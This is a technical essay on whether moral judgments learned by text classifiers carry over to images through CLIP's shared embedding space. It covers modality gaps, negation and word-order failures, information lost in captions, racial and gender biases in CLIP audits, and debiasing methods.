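Two models with the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than 10 points on ImageNet, and the model with the smallest gap is by far the worst. Raising the temperature closes the gap but also removes the pressure to distinguish between similar items, as zero-shot classification requires.

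Fahim and colleagues had reported the opposite, finding that their added terms slightly improved average accuracy on five image datasets. But they had replaced CLIP's final layer with a smaller, randomly initialized one, and in the 128-dimensional version they report in detail, standard training reached only 13% accuracy on ImageNet. An improvement over such a low baseline may not carry over to an intact model, and it did not in the experiment by Mager and colleagues.

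ImageNet accuracy is not the right measure for every purpose either. Mager and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to detect objects in MS-COCO. The high-temperature model did best, with an average precision of 70% on images, against 18% for the standard model. They trained and tested these classifiers within each modality, so the result does not show whether a classifier trained on text embeddings would work on image embeddings.

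## Moral information lost between text, image and embedding

Even if training closed the modality gap completely, so that every photograph had exactly the same embedding as its caption, a text-trained classifier could still give both the same wrong score. The text encoder may have dropped the detail that decided the moral label, or the photograph may never have shown it.

### Texts that do not fit

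CLIP's text encoder was trained on short captions and accepts at most 77 tokens. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), which introduced a set of very detailed image descriptions, reports that they average 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. At that rate, an average long post in ETHICS, with 417 words, is about 480 tokens, so the encoder processes only the first sixth of it.

Jeong and colleagues reprint one such post, by a student who changed seats on a school trip. The part that fits in CLIP's text encoder describes the seating plan and begins to introduce the classmate in the next seat. The moral question arises in the last paragraph, where the student lied to a teacher about feeling sick in order to get away. ETHICS labels the post as not wrong, but a classifier built on CLIP cannot use the lie or the reasons for it to learn that judgment, because neither reaches the encoder.

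CLIP may lose information from the later parts of a text even when the text is within the length limit. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy at retrieving the right image improved little as captions grew beyond 20 tokens. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that this bias towards the start of a text persists even after training on long captions, although simple changes to the training texts reduce it.

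In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, CLIP did not consistently do better on the short ETHICS scenarios than on long posts, although by this reasoning it should, since the scenarios average 16 words. Accuracy on the short scenarios was higher on the hard test but lower on the normal one, and their AUC was 49.5%, no better than chance, against 57.5% for long posts. This may be because the short scenarios come in pairs with similar wording, so the label often depends on a small difference that the encoder may not preserve.

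Newer versions of CLIP accept more text. *Long-CLIP* raises the limit to 248 tokens by keeping the first 20 position vectors, which mark each token's place in the text, and stretching the other 57 to four times their number. That limit is still only about half the length of an average ETHICS post. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) has the same limit and averages 77.2% on seven tests of matching images with captions, more than earlier long-text versions. *β-CLIP* (2025) cites evidence that training on long captions can make a model worse at matching short ones.

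### Who hits whom

"The man hits the boy" and "the boy hits the man" contain the same words. An encoder that only added up one vector per word would give both sentences the same embedding, so any classifier using that embedding would give them the same score. The score might be enough to detect that something wrong is happening, but it could not show who is to blame, and many people would judge the man more harshly than the boy.

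The problem is worse for ETHICS because its labels apply to the narrator. "I left after my grandmother fell" describes something wrong, while "My grandmother fell after I left" does not. With the same embedding, both would get the same score $p$, and their combined loss would be

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the best the classifier could do is remain undecided about both.

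CLIP is a little less crude than this because its text encoder processes word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much word order affects a caption's match with an image. They cropped photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations, to show two objects each. Each crop came with a correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and a version with the objects swapped. In 23,937 such cases, CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average for verbs was 61%. When the researchers instead swapped the descriptions in captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door", CLIP was right 62% of the time.

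They trace the weakness to contrastive training. When they shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections, most models still matched captions with images nearly as well as before. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can reach a low loss without representing word order. In the batch of three used earlier to explain CLIP's loss, the model only has to distinguish "two men fighting" from captions about a hug and a bowl of soup.

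Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further with swapped captions among the wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, got 81% of the relations and 71% of the descriptions right. These gains may be partly superficial. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found such improvements overstated, because the tests did not check whether a model also accepts rewordings that keep the meaning.

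To measure how much of the difficulty comes from combining facts, Gandhi and colleagues compared whole captions with the same facts tested one at a time, such as whether there is a sofa, whether it is brown and whether it is in the living room. Models did worse on the whole captions, but combining facts explained only part of their errors. They also got worse at recognizing objects, attributes or relations as a caption included more of that type. A sentence in which several people act on one another should therefore be especially hard.

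There is some direct evidence that sentence structure matters for moral categories. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) trained classifiers to predict which moral foundation a short description violates. On one set of 132 descriptions, averaging the word vectors gave 29% accuracy, using the main verb alone gave 46%, and encoding the whole sentence gave 58%. The sentence encoder was also a better model in other ways, so its lead can't be attributed to word order alone. It still made mistakes with negation, such as classing "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" as charitable.

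### Negation

Many wrongs consist of not doing something, such as not helping or not paying. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples from images, videos and medical scans. In the multiple-choice part, a model has to match an image with one of four sentences that differ in what they affirm or deny. CLIP's best result was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one of the image collections, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct sentence was an affirmation and 3% when it was a negation. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

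A result of 3% is far below chance, so CLIP is not just guessing. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" scores well because it contains the word "dog". In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by ranking photographs by their similarity to "a dog" and to "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. With the plain query, a photograph with the object outscored one without it 88% of the time. With "no" added, the photograph without the object won 11.2% of the time, close to the 12% expected if "no" had no effect.

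Violent pictures would therefore tend to score highest on a written label such as "an image with no violence".

Further training helps only to a limited extent. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on tens of millions of captions with negations, which raised its multiple-choice accuracy on MS-COCO photographs from 39% to 54%. But when Alshehri and colleagues gave this model and four other modified versions the "no dog" test, all five scored between 9% and 19%. Detecting the object with ordinary CLIP and subtracting the result from 1 gave 88.7% on the same test. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) also corrects the comparison without retraining the encoders, and reaches 79.5% on the MS-COCO multiple-choice questions.

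A text-trained classifier uses the text embedding without comparing it to an image, so it can detect negation only if the embedding records it, which it probably does to some extent. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a middle layer of CLIP's text encoder to distinguish captions from their negated versions. It was at least 99% accurate, though later layers encoded the difference less clearly. Alshehri and colleagues found that adding "not" shifts the final embedding in a similar direction for different objects.

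An ETHICS classifier could therefore learn from sentences like "I did not help him" that "help" combined with a negation often indicates wrongdoing. But a photograph of someone walking past an injured man contains neither help nor a negation, so this pattern would probably be of little use for judging the photograph, even if it worked perfectly on text.

### Encoders built on language models

Making CLIP's text encoder bigger does not seem to solve these problems. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that enlarging the encoder stopped improving results, and replaced it with a language model. Other developers start from a multimodal language model and train it to produce embeddings. *CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many such models with versions of CLIP. On NegBench, the paper's own models averaged about 0.6, while three CLIP-style models scored between 0.19 and 0.26. Swapped words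 remained difficult for its best model, which scored 0.64 when a caption swapped two details that were both in the picture, compared with 0.82 when a caption replaced one detail with another.

Part of the remaining loss comes from reducing a text to one vector before comparing it with an image. *MLLMCLIP* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SugarCrepe, a set of images each with one correct and one altered caption, to test multimodal language models and embedding models built on them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

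| Base model | Image and captions processed together | Embeddings compared |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 94.5% | 83.0% |

The same base model scores 12 to 20 points lower when it must encode each input as a separate vector. The results for negation are less clear. In Song and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.739 when it processed image and text together, while their 8B embedding model scored 0.496. At 2B, however, the embedding models did better than the base model. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also found that 20 models that answer questions about images did much worse when the questions contained a negation.

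A moral classifier trained on one of these newer encoders would probably make fewer mistakes about who did what, but the encoder still cannot supply facts that the photograph does not show.

### What a photograph leaves out

In the ETHICS sentence "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", the word "expired" does most of the moral work. A photograph of the event would show a person feeding a dog. Many other facts that affect blame are just as hard to see, as in these invented cases:

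| Missing fact | What the camera records | Harmless version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A woman picks up a wallet in the street | She plans to return it | She plans to keep it |
| Consent | A man photographs a woman on a beach | She asked him to | She told him to stop |
| History | A man rides away on a bicycle | He owns it | He has just stolen it |
| Consequence | A man leaves a gate open | Nothing happens | A neighbour's dog runs into traffic |

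If a wrong act and an acceptable one produce the same photograph, any classifier that receives only the photograph must give both the same answer. Let $q$ be the share of such photographs in which the act was wrong. The highest possible accuracy on them is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. If 5% of the people photographed feeding a dog were doing something wrong, a classifier would be most accurate if it always answered "not wrong". It would be right 95% of the time but miss every wrong act. Better alignment between text and images cannot raise this limit.

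Jeong and colleagues recognize the problem and chose pictures whose morality was intuitive, which makes their test set easier than real photographs would be. The pictures they found by searching for "affair" had an average immorality score of 0.766. A couple's meeting is an affair only if at least one of them is married to someone else, and the picture may not show that. The classifier may have picked up on secretive poses, or it may give high scores to couples in general. Finding out which would require a comparison with pictures of ordinary couples.

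SMID cannot measure this loss either, because its raters saw only the photographs and had to guess at intentions and history. Their average rating describes how a scene looks to strangers, so a classifier could predict the ratings perfectly and still misjudge what happened.

Appearance alone carries some moral information. Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, trained an image network to sort SMID photographs into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each moral foundation. It classified 27.4% of the test images correctly. A classifier given only the probabilities of 1,000 kinds of object reached 23.6%, so much of the useful information may have been about which objects were present. The network was a version of AlexNet, a 2012 design, and a modern encoder might extract more of this information.

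### What a caption leaves out

A description of a picture can also omit things that the picture shows. Zhu and colleagues measured this by fitting the ridge regression mentioned earlier to SMID photographs, to captions generated by Microsoft's Azure AI, and to both together.

Ridge regression predicts each rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Let $X$ be a table with one embedding per row, $y$ the list of human ratings and $w$ the weights. The method chooses the weights that minimize

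$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \alpha\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. A CLIP embedding has 512 numbers and the training set has only about 2,350 photographs, so without a penalty the weights could fit chance patterns in those photographs. Zhu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training set and checking the predictions on it.

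They report the results as $R^2$, which compares the model's errors with those of a rule that always predicts the average rating:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted rating for image $i$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the real ratings. Suppose three images have ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always predicting the average, 3, would give a total of 2, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0.

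| Input | Morality | Average of six moral scales |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, as an unordered set of words | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Caption, best text-only sentence encoder | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Caption, CLIP | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Photograph in grey, CLIP | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Photograph in colour, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Caption and colour photograph, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The captions evidently did so much worse than the photographs because they lacked information that the photographs contained. CLIP's weakness with language is probably not the cause, because encoders that are better at language did no better overall, and even an unordered set of words came within 0.06 of CLIP's average for captions.

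The loss was smallest for authority, where $R^2$ fell from 0.66 to 0.52, and larger for fairness, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.35. A likely explanation is that a caption can convey authority with a single noun, while unfair treatment has no similarly clear marker. Zhu and colleagues found that "soldier" and "police" were among the words most closely linked to authority.

Adding the caption to the photograph raised the average only from 0.627 to 0.632, too small a difference to mean much with about 590 test images. This is to be expected, since Azure's only input was the photograph.

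In all these comparisons, Zhu and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of input, so their study measures what captions leave out but does not test cross-modal transfer. Testing transfer would require fitting the regression to caption embeddings and then running it on image embeddings, where the modality gap could cause further errors.

### Judging the caption instead of the image

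These results point to a risk in the cascade. The model that judges the description never receives what the captioning model left out, much as a transcript omits the speaker's tone of voice. However, the judging model can be much better at language than CLIP's text encoder, and users can read the description to see what the judgment was based on. Zhu and colleagues did not test the benefit of a stronger language model, because they used the same simple regression for captions and photographs.

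More detailed captions might close much of the difference between 0.43 and 0.63. A current multimodal model can write several paragraphs about faces, injuries, gestures and who is touching whom. The descriptions of more than 1,000 words in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* suggest how much a one-sentence caption omits. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, since they used a single captioning service and did not vary the level of detail. A good test would keep their photographs and regression and change only the length of the captions. It would also need a text encoder that accepts long inputs, because CLIP would cut off most of the added detail.

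Longer captions may still omit morally relevant details, because the captioning model selects what to include before anyone has asked a moral question. For example, a caption might describe all the furniture in a room but leave out a person's frightened expression. Telling the model what to look for can help, but it may then describe threats that are not in the image.

Captions by people who know the event can add facts that no camera recorded. Zhu and colleagues also applied their model to photographs from the *New York Times*, including one captioned "Children receiving treatment after the gas attack". The photograph may show only children and medical staff, while the caption gives the cause of their injuries. A model that captions the image without this information may infer the wrong cause, and a text model would then judge the scene as if that cause were correct.

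Some images may get no caption. Zhu and colleagues also tried Google's Vertex AI, but its safety rules stopped it from describing some sensitive images, so they used Azure for the whole analysis. A cascade could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but it would then flag a news photograph of a war crime and a picture made to celebrate one for the same reason.

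## Social biases and misleading cues in the shared space

A text-trained classifier can also respond to features of a photograph that should not affect the judgment, such as a person's race or the background. This can happen even if its training sentences never mention race. The bias can come from CLIP's image encoder, which learned where to place faces in the shared space from the captions that accompanied them on the web.

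### How the bias reaches the classifier

Suppose web captions for photographs of people from group A often contain words such as "arrested" or "suspect", while captions for group B rarely do. During contrastive training, a face from group A is weak evidence that the right caption is about crime. The encoder can lower its loss by placing all faces from group A, even those in ordinary portraits, slightly closer to crime words.

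In a simplified space with two dimensions, let the first number measure closeness to text about crime and the second record the group. A classifier trained on sentences has weights (2, 0) and an intercept of −0.2, and labels anything with a score above 0 immoral:

| Photograph | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait, group A | (0.3, 1) | 0.4 |
| Portrait, group B | (−0.1, −1) | −0.4 |

The classifier gives the group itself no weight, yet it flags only the portrait from group A. Centring the image embeddings by subtracting their mean, (0.1, 0), doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers both scores by 0.2 and leaves the difference between them at 0.8.

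Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for such patterns in a public collection of image-text pairs that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They used other models to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people, then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Among images with these words, the share of people labeled as men was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share labeled Black was 51% higher and the share labeled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, while the shares labeled White and East Asian were each 22% lower. The race labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the model.

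The researchers also tested whether captions predict bias in CLIP. For 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in images captioned with the word to how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP's space. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in closeness, depending on which pictures they used. The link between captions and CLIP's geometry is therefore well supported for gender. It is plausible for race, but those results were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions came with pictures of non-white people.

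CLIP can also associate words of praise with one group. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) generated 100 images to match the CLIP embedding of "A successful student in university". A second CLIP model classified all 100 as showing a man. The second model may share the first one's bias, but it classified all 100 images as showing a woman when the phrase included "female student".

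### Crime labels for faces

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit by OpenAI of its own model. The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP classified 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, three terms related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four for animals. The model gave each face the label whose embedding was most similar to that of the image.

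| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as faces of any other racial group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Among racial groups, White faces received these labels most often, which doesn't fit the pattern that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION captions. One possible reason is that CLIP assigns a crime label only when it matches the face better than the correct label does. Captions rarely mention that someone is white, so "white man" may be a poor match even for a white man's face.

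CLIP's classifications depend heavily on the labels it can choose from. In a further test, Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" while keeping the faces and the encoder the same. The share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7% because CLIP had a better option.

These percentages do not predict how often a classifier trained on ETHICS would flag each group, because such a classifier compares a single score with a threshold instead of choosing among competing labels. Nobody appears to have tested one on portraits that differ only in race or gender. The audits show that CLIP's space contains associations that could bias the classifier, but the size of any bias would depend on the classifier's weights.

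### Clothing, age and expression

Most later studies avoid competing labels by using an embedding association test, which measures whether one group's embeddings are closer than another's to a set of words. For an image embedding $w$ and two sets of words $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, it computes

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average $s$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the images. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the group averages are 0.03 and 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.025, $d$ is 0.8. A large effect can therefore come from a very small difference in similarity, and that difference may change a classifier's decision only for images close to the threshold.

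Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine models with standardized photographs of ten white women, each showing the same emotions in a black shirt and in a bra. Anger was more strongly associated with the clothed photographs in seven of the models (effect sizes up to 1.37), and sadness was in five (up to 1.61). A captioning system built on CLIP also used emotion words less than half as often for the partially clothed women. A classifier that detects harm from signs of distress might therefore miss it when the victim is partly undressed.

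The researchers also compared ordinary photographs of male and female professionals. The women's photographs were more closely associated than the men's with sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of their profession. This was true in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. A classifier that had learned to rate sexual content as immoral could give these women higher immorality scores than the men.

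Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models for associations between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant concepts. In 79% of 3,406 results, the association ran in the same direction as in people. However, this figure includes non-social comparisons of flowers with insects and of musical instruments with weapons, which produced the largest effects.

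The tests that compared images of people with written words are the closest to what a text-trained classifier does. On average, Black people were closer to pleasant words than White people, and older people were closer than younger people, which is the opposite of the expected pattern. When the people were also represented by text, younger people were closer to pleasant words. Developers who checked a moral classifier for age bias using only sentences could therefore be wrong about which group it disadvantages in photographs. The race result also does not rule out the harms in OpenAI's audit, because a face can be close to pleasant words in general and still be close to a particular insult.

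In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used synthetic faces to vary one feature at a time. Age, gender and race all affected how CLIP rated the faces on social traits, and the ratings for Black women were extreme across different ages and expressions. Facial expression had more effect than age, and lighting had about as much as age. Lighting has nothing to do with character, so a moral score based on an embedding space like CLIP's could change for irrelevant reasons.

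### Larger datasets and newer encoders

Larger datasets do not reliably reduce these biases. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) repeated OpenAI's test with models of the same design trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. The larger dataset strengthened the association between Black faces and the label "criminal". In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found that models trained on more data more closely reproduce the structure of people's snap judgments of faces.

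Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, measured the relative gap between groups. If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the gap is 4/8, or 0.5. They compared two encoder sizes on two image collections. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION image-text pairs widened the average racial gap in three of the four comparisons. For the larger encoder on FairFace, it rose from 2.76 to 4.02. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that more LAION data increases bias, but their results are not fully consistent with this, since the smaller encoder's gap on FairFace fell from 1.64 to 1.30.

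Ghate and colleagues tested many more models and found no significant effect of dataset size or model size. The choice of dataset mattered much more. Bias was strongest in models trained on DFN, a collection that used a neural network to select good image-text pairs. It was weakest in models trained on older collections such as Conceptual 12M, which replaces people's names with the word "person". Ghate and colleagues suspect that removing names helped, although the two collections differ in many other ways.

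Hiding faces during training is not enough to remove social bias. *DataComp* (2023) reports that models trained on pictures with blurred faces could still predict race and gender well above chance, perhaps from skin colour or from faces the blurring had missed. The models also labelled many people as criminals. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested four models, including the newer SigLIP 2, in ten languages and reports that multilingual training did not remove the bias either.

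### News photographs from different regions

A difference between groups in a model's scores can also come from what the photographs show. Zhu and colleagues applied their regression, which predicts SMID ratings from CLIP embeddings, to *New York Times* images from 2010 to 2018. Images in the sections on New York and the United States had higher morality scores than those on Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Images from Africa and the Middle East were also more strongly associated with care and purity, the moral foundations concerned with suffering and contamination.

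Zhu and colleagues describe this as evidence of implicit bias in the news images, but add that most of the images from Africa and the Middle East show war and its aftermath. A completely fair model would also give those images a low average score. Suppose it gives every war photograph a 2 and every other photograph a 3.2, regardless of region. If 60% of the photographs from one region and 10% from another show war, the regional averages are 2.48 and 3.08.

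Real events, the editors' choice of pictures and the model could each contribute to the difference. An editor who covers a country only when there is fighting creates a skewed impression of it, even if every photograph and every score is accurate. The model could add to this by scoring a clinic in Nairobi lower than a similar clinic in New York. The model also used the newspaper's captions, so a country's name alone might lower the score.

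Zhu and colleagues had no human ratings for the news images, so their results cannot separate these causes. It would help to compare scores for photographs of similar scenes from different regions, and to rescore the same images after removing place names from the captions. Without such tests, a moderation service that used these scores might suppress news from countries at war and treat the result as a moral finding.

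### Backgrounds, objects and written words

Even pictures without people contain misleading cues. Moral classifiers are most often misled by objects that commonly appear near wrong acts, like the gas masks that Q16 flagged in ImageNet. Objects that commonly appear near good acts can mislead them too, as a referee might in a picture of an unfair match. Zhu and colleagues found that sports pictures scored highest for relevance to fairness, and noted that many of them show referees.

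*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the effect of such cues on 194 encoders. One of its tests, UrbanCars, pastes cars onto city or country backgrounds and adds a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must distinguish city cars from country cars, even when both the background and the object suggest the wrong answer. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object.

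Model size correlated at 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but at only 0.05 with the score on UrbanCars, which tests how models handle several misleading cues at once. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. A large SigLIP 2 model scored 73.6% on UrbanCars, while an older SigLIP model that was slightly less accurate on ImageNet scored 86.4%. Developers who choose an encoder for its ImageNet accuracy therefore learn little about how it will handle such cues together.

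More data and better selection helped. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on a similarly large unfiltered collection. Sarridis and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize hair colour when it did not match the gender it usually appears with. Models trained on DFN did best, though Ghate and colleagues had linked the same family of collections to the strongest social bias. These results are compatible because a filter that keeps accurate captions helps a model recognize blond men, but also keeps accurate captions that show one group mostly in connection with crime.

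Marks added to a photograph can also change its meaning. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) found that drawing a circle around a person made CLIP more likely to match the image with "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The paper suggests that the training data included police footage and missing person reports with similar marks. A newspaper or sports broadcaster may circle someone for different reasons.

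Written words are a stronger cue, because CLIP learned to read some of the text in pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed that a handwritten label could outweigh the object it was attached to. CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. In a moral classifier, a banner reading "Stop the killing" could place an image of a peaceful march close to sentences about killing. CLIP's weakness with negation makes this more likely. Researchers cannot use SMID to measure the problem, because its creators removed images with prominent text.

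*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reduces the influence of written words on CLIP's image embeddings by finding a projection of the space that removes much of the information about spelling. A simpler option is to detect the text, cover it before scoring the picture and have a language model judge the words separately. Either approach can lose meaning that depends on the words and picture together, as when a harmless photograph of a person carries a hateful slogan. People can also deliberately alter inputs to mislead these encoders, so a moderation system should not depend on a single score.

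### Whose judgments the labels record

The classifier also picks up a second set of biases from the people who labelled its training data. The labels in ETHICS mostly reflect the judgments of English speakers in North America and Britain, and those in SMID reflect the judgments of Americans and students in Melbourne, so a system built on either dataset applies these groups' norms to images from everywhere.

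The high agreement between ETHICS labels and workers in India is weak evidence of universal values, since the cases were clear-cut and the Indian workers had to know English and use the same American website. Countries differ more on dilemmas without a clear answer. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

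Transfer to images can increase these differences. Writers of English scenarios describe situations they know, but a photo collection can contain customs from anywhere. A picture of animal slaughter at a religious festival may lie close to sentences about cruelty to animals, even though no rater was asked about the festival. The classifier would then apply an American judgment of one act to a different act in another country.

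Collecting labels from more countries would reveal such disagreements, but averaging the labels into one score would hide them again. A classifier could instead predict how each group of raters would judge an image and let the user decide whose judgment applies. This would not correct the image encoder, which was trained on captions that also came largely from English-language and Western sources. Girrbach and colleagues found that in LAION-400M, people who looked White appeared about four times as often as people in the next largest group.

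### Removing directions from the space

One common way to reduce demographic bias is to remove the directions that encode gender or race. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in such a direction and $w$ contains the classifier's weights, the corrected weights are

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

The effect of removing a direction depends on which one is chosen. In the example with two portraits, the bias is in the first number, where group A's portraits are closer to crime. Removing the direction (0, 1) changes nothing, even though the second number records the group, because the classifier's weights, (2, 0), are at right angles to that direction.

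The group direction, from one portrait to the other, is (0.4, 2). Removing it from the weights changes them to about (1.92, −0.38), and both portraits then score −0.01. The correction removes little of the weights' length here because the group direction is nearly at right angles to them. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the corrected weights keep a fraction $\sin\theta$ of their original length. At 30 degrees, the weights would lose half their length, and the classifier would lose much of its ability to detect wrongdoing.

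A method called Bias Prompts finds the directions from written words, such as "male" and "female". If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of those words, then

$$P = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

removes everything that lies in the directions they span, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A further adjustment brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. The method changes only text embeddings and requires no training.

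Al Sahili and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's CLIP and tested the result on FairFace. The gaps are relative differences in how often groups received a crime label:

| Encoder | Gender gap, before and after | Racial gap, before and after | Faces with a crime label, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |

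In each encoder, one gap shrank and the other grew, while the share of people labelled as criminals more than doubled. Part of the apparent improvement could come from how the gap is measured. If two groups have rates of 12% and 8%, the relative gap is 0.5. Adding 20 points to both rates lowers it to 0.14, although the model wrongly labels many more people in both groups as criminals. The paper reports the shares of people labelled as criminals, but their increase does not fit its conclusion that debiasing "reduces but does not eliminate harm".

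Methods that require training had smaller side effects on crime labels in an open version of ViT-B/32. Prompt Array adds learned tokens to the text so that a second network cannot infer gender or race from the similarity scores. It left the share of faces with a crime label at about 6% but widened the gender gap from 0.45 to 0.71. SANER trains a small extra layer to keep neutral words such as "person" equally close to their male and female versions. It narrowed the gender gap to 0.21, but the share of faces with a crime label rose to about 10%. Both methods reduced the racial gap slightly, from 1.64 to about 1.5.

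Removing information about social groups can also harm moral judgment. For example, a classifier that cannot detect race would be unable to recognize the injustice in a photograph of a racially segregated waiting room. Ghate and colleagues also found that models with stronger associations between weapons and unpleasantness tended to perform better on ordinary image tasks, so developers cannot simply suppress every association with good and bad.

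In a more selective approach, Zhang and colleagues used text to find where an image classifier would fail, then trained it further on sentences about those cases. For a gender classifier trained on few Black faces, the method correctly identified Black people as the group with the lowest accuracy, but the extra training raised that accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.8%. The method worked much better for waterbirds photographed on land, where accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6%. Developers could train a moral classifier on matched sentences that differ only in the group they mention, but Ghate and colleagues' results for age suggest that photographs would still be needed to check whether the correction worked.

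## Transfer from text to speech, sound and video

Judgments learned from text transfer most easily to speech, because a recording of the words "I kicked my dog" has one correct transcript, while a photograph of someone kicking a dog fits many captions. A model can learn to give the recording and its transcript the same embedding. Transfer is harder for other sounds, which have no transcript, and for video, where the model must also represent the order of events.

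### Training speech to match its transcript

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built a joint space for text and speech in two stages. They first trained a text encoder for 200 languages together with a decoder, which turns an embedding back into a sentence. The decoder has to translate each sentence from a single vector, so the encoder must fit the sentence's meaning into that vector.

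They then froze the text encoder and trained speech encoders on recordings with transcripts, eventually in 37 languages. If $s_i$ is the embedding of recording $i$ and $t_i$ is the embedding of its transcript, training lowers the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|s_i - t_i\|^2$$

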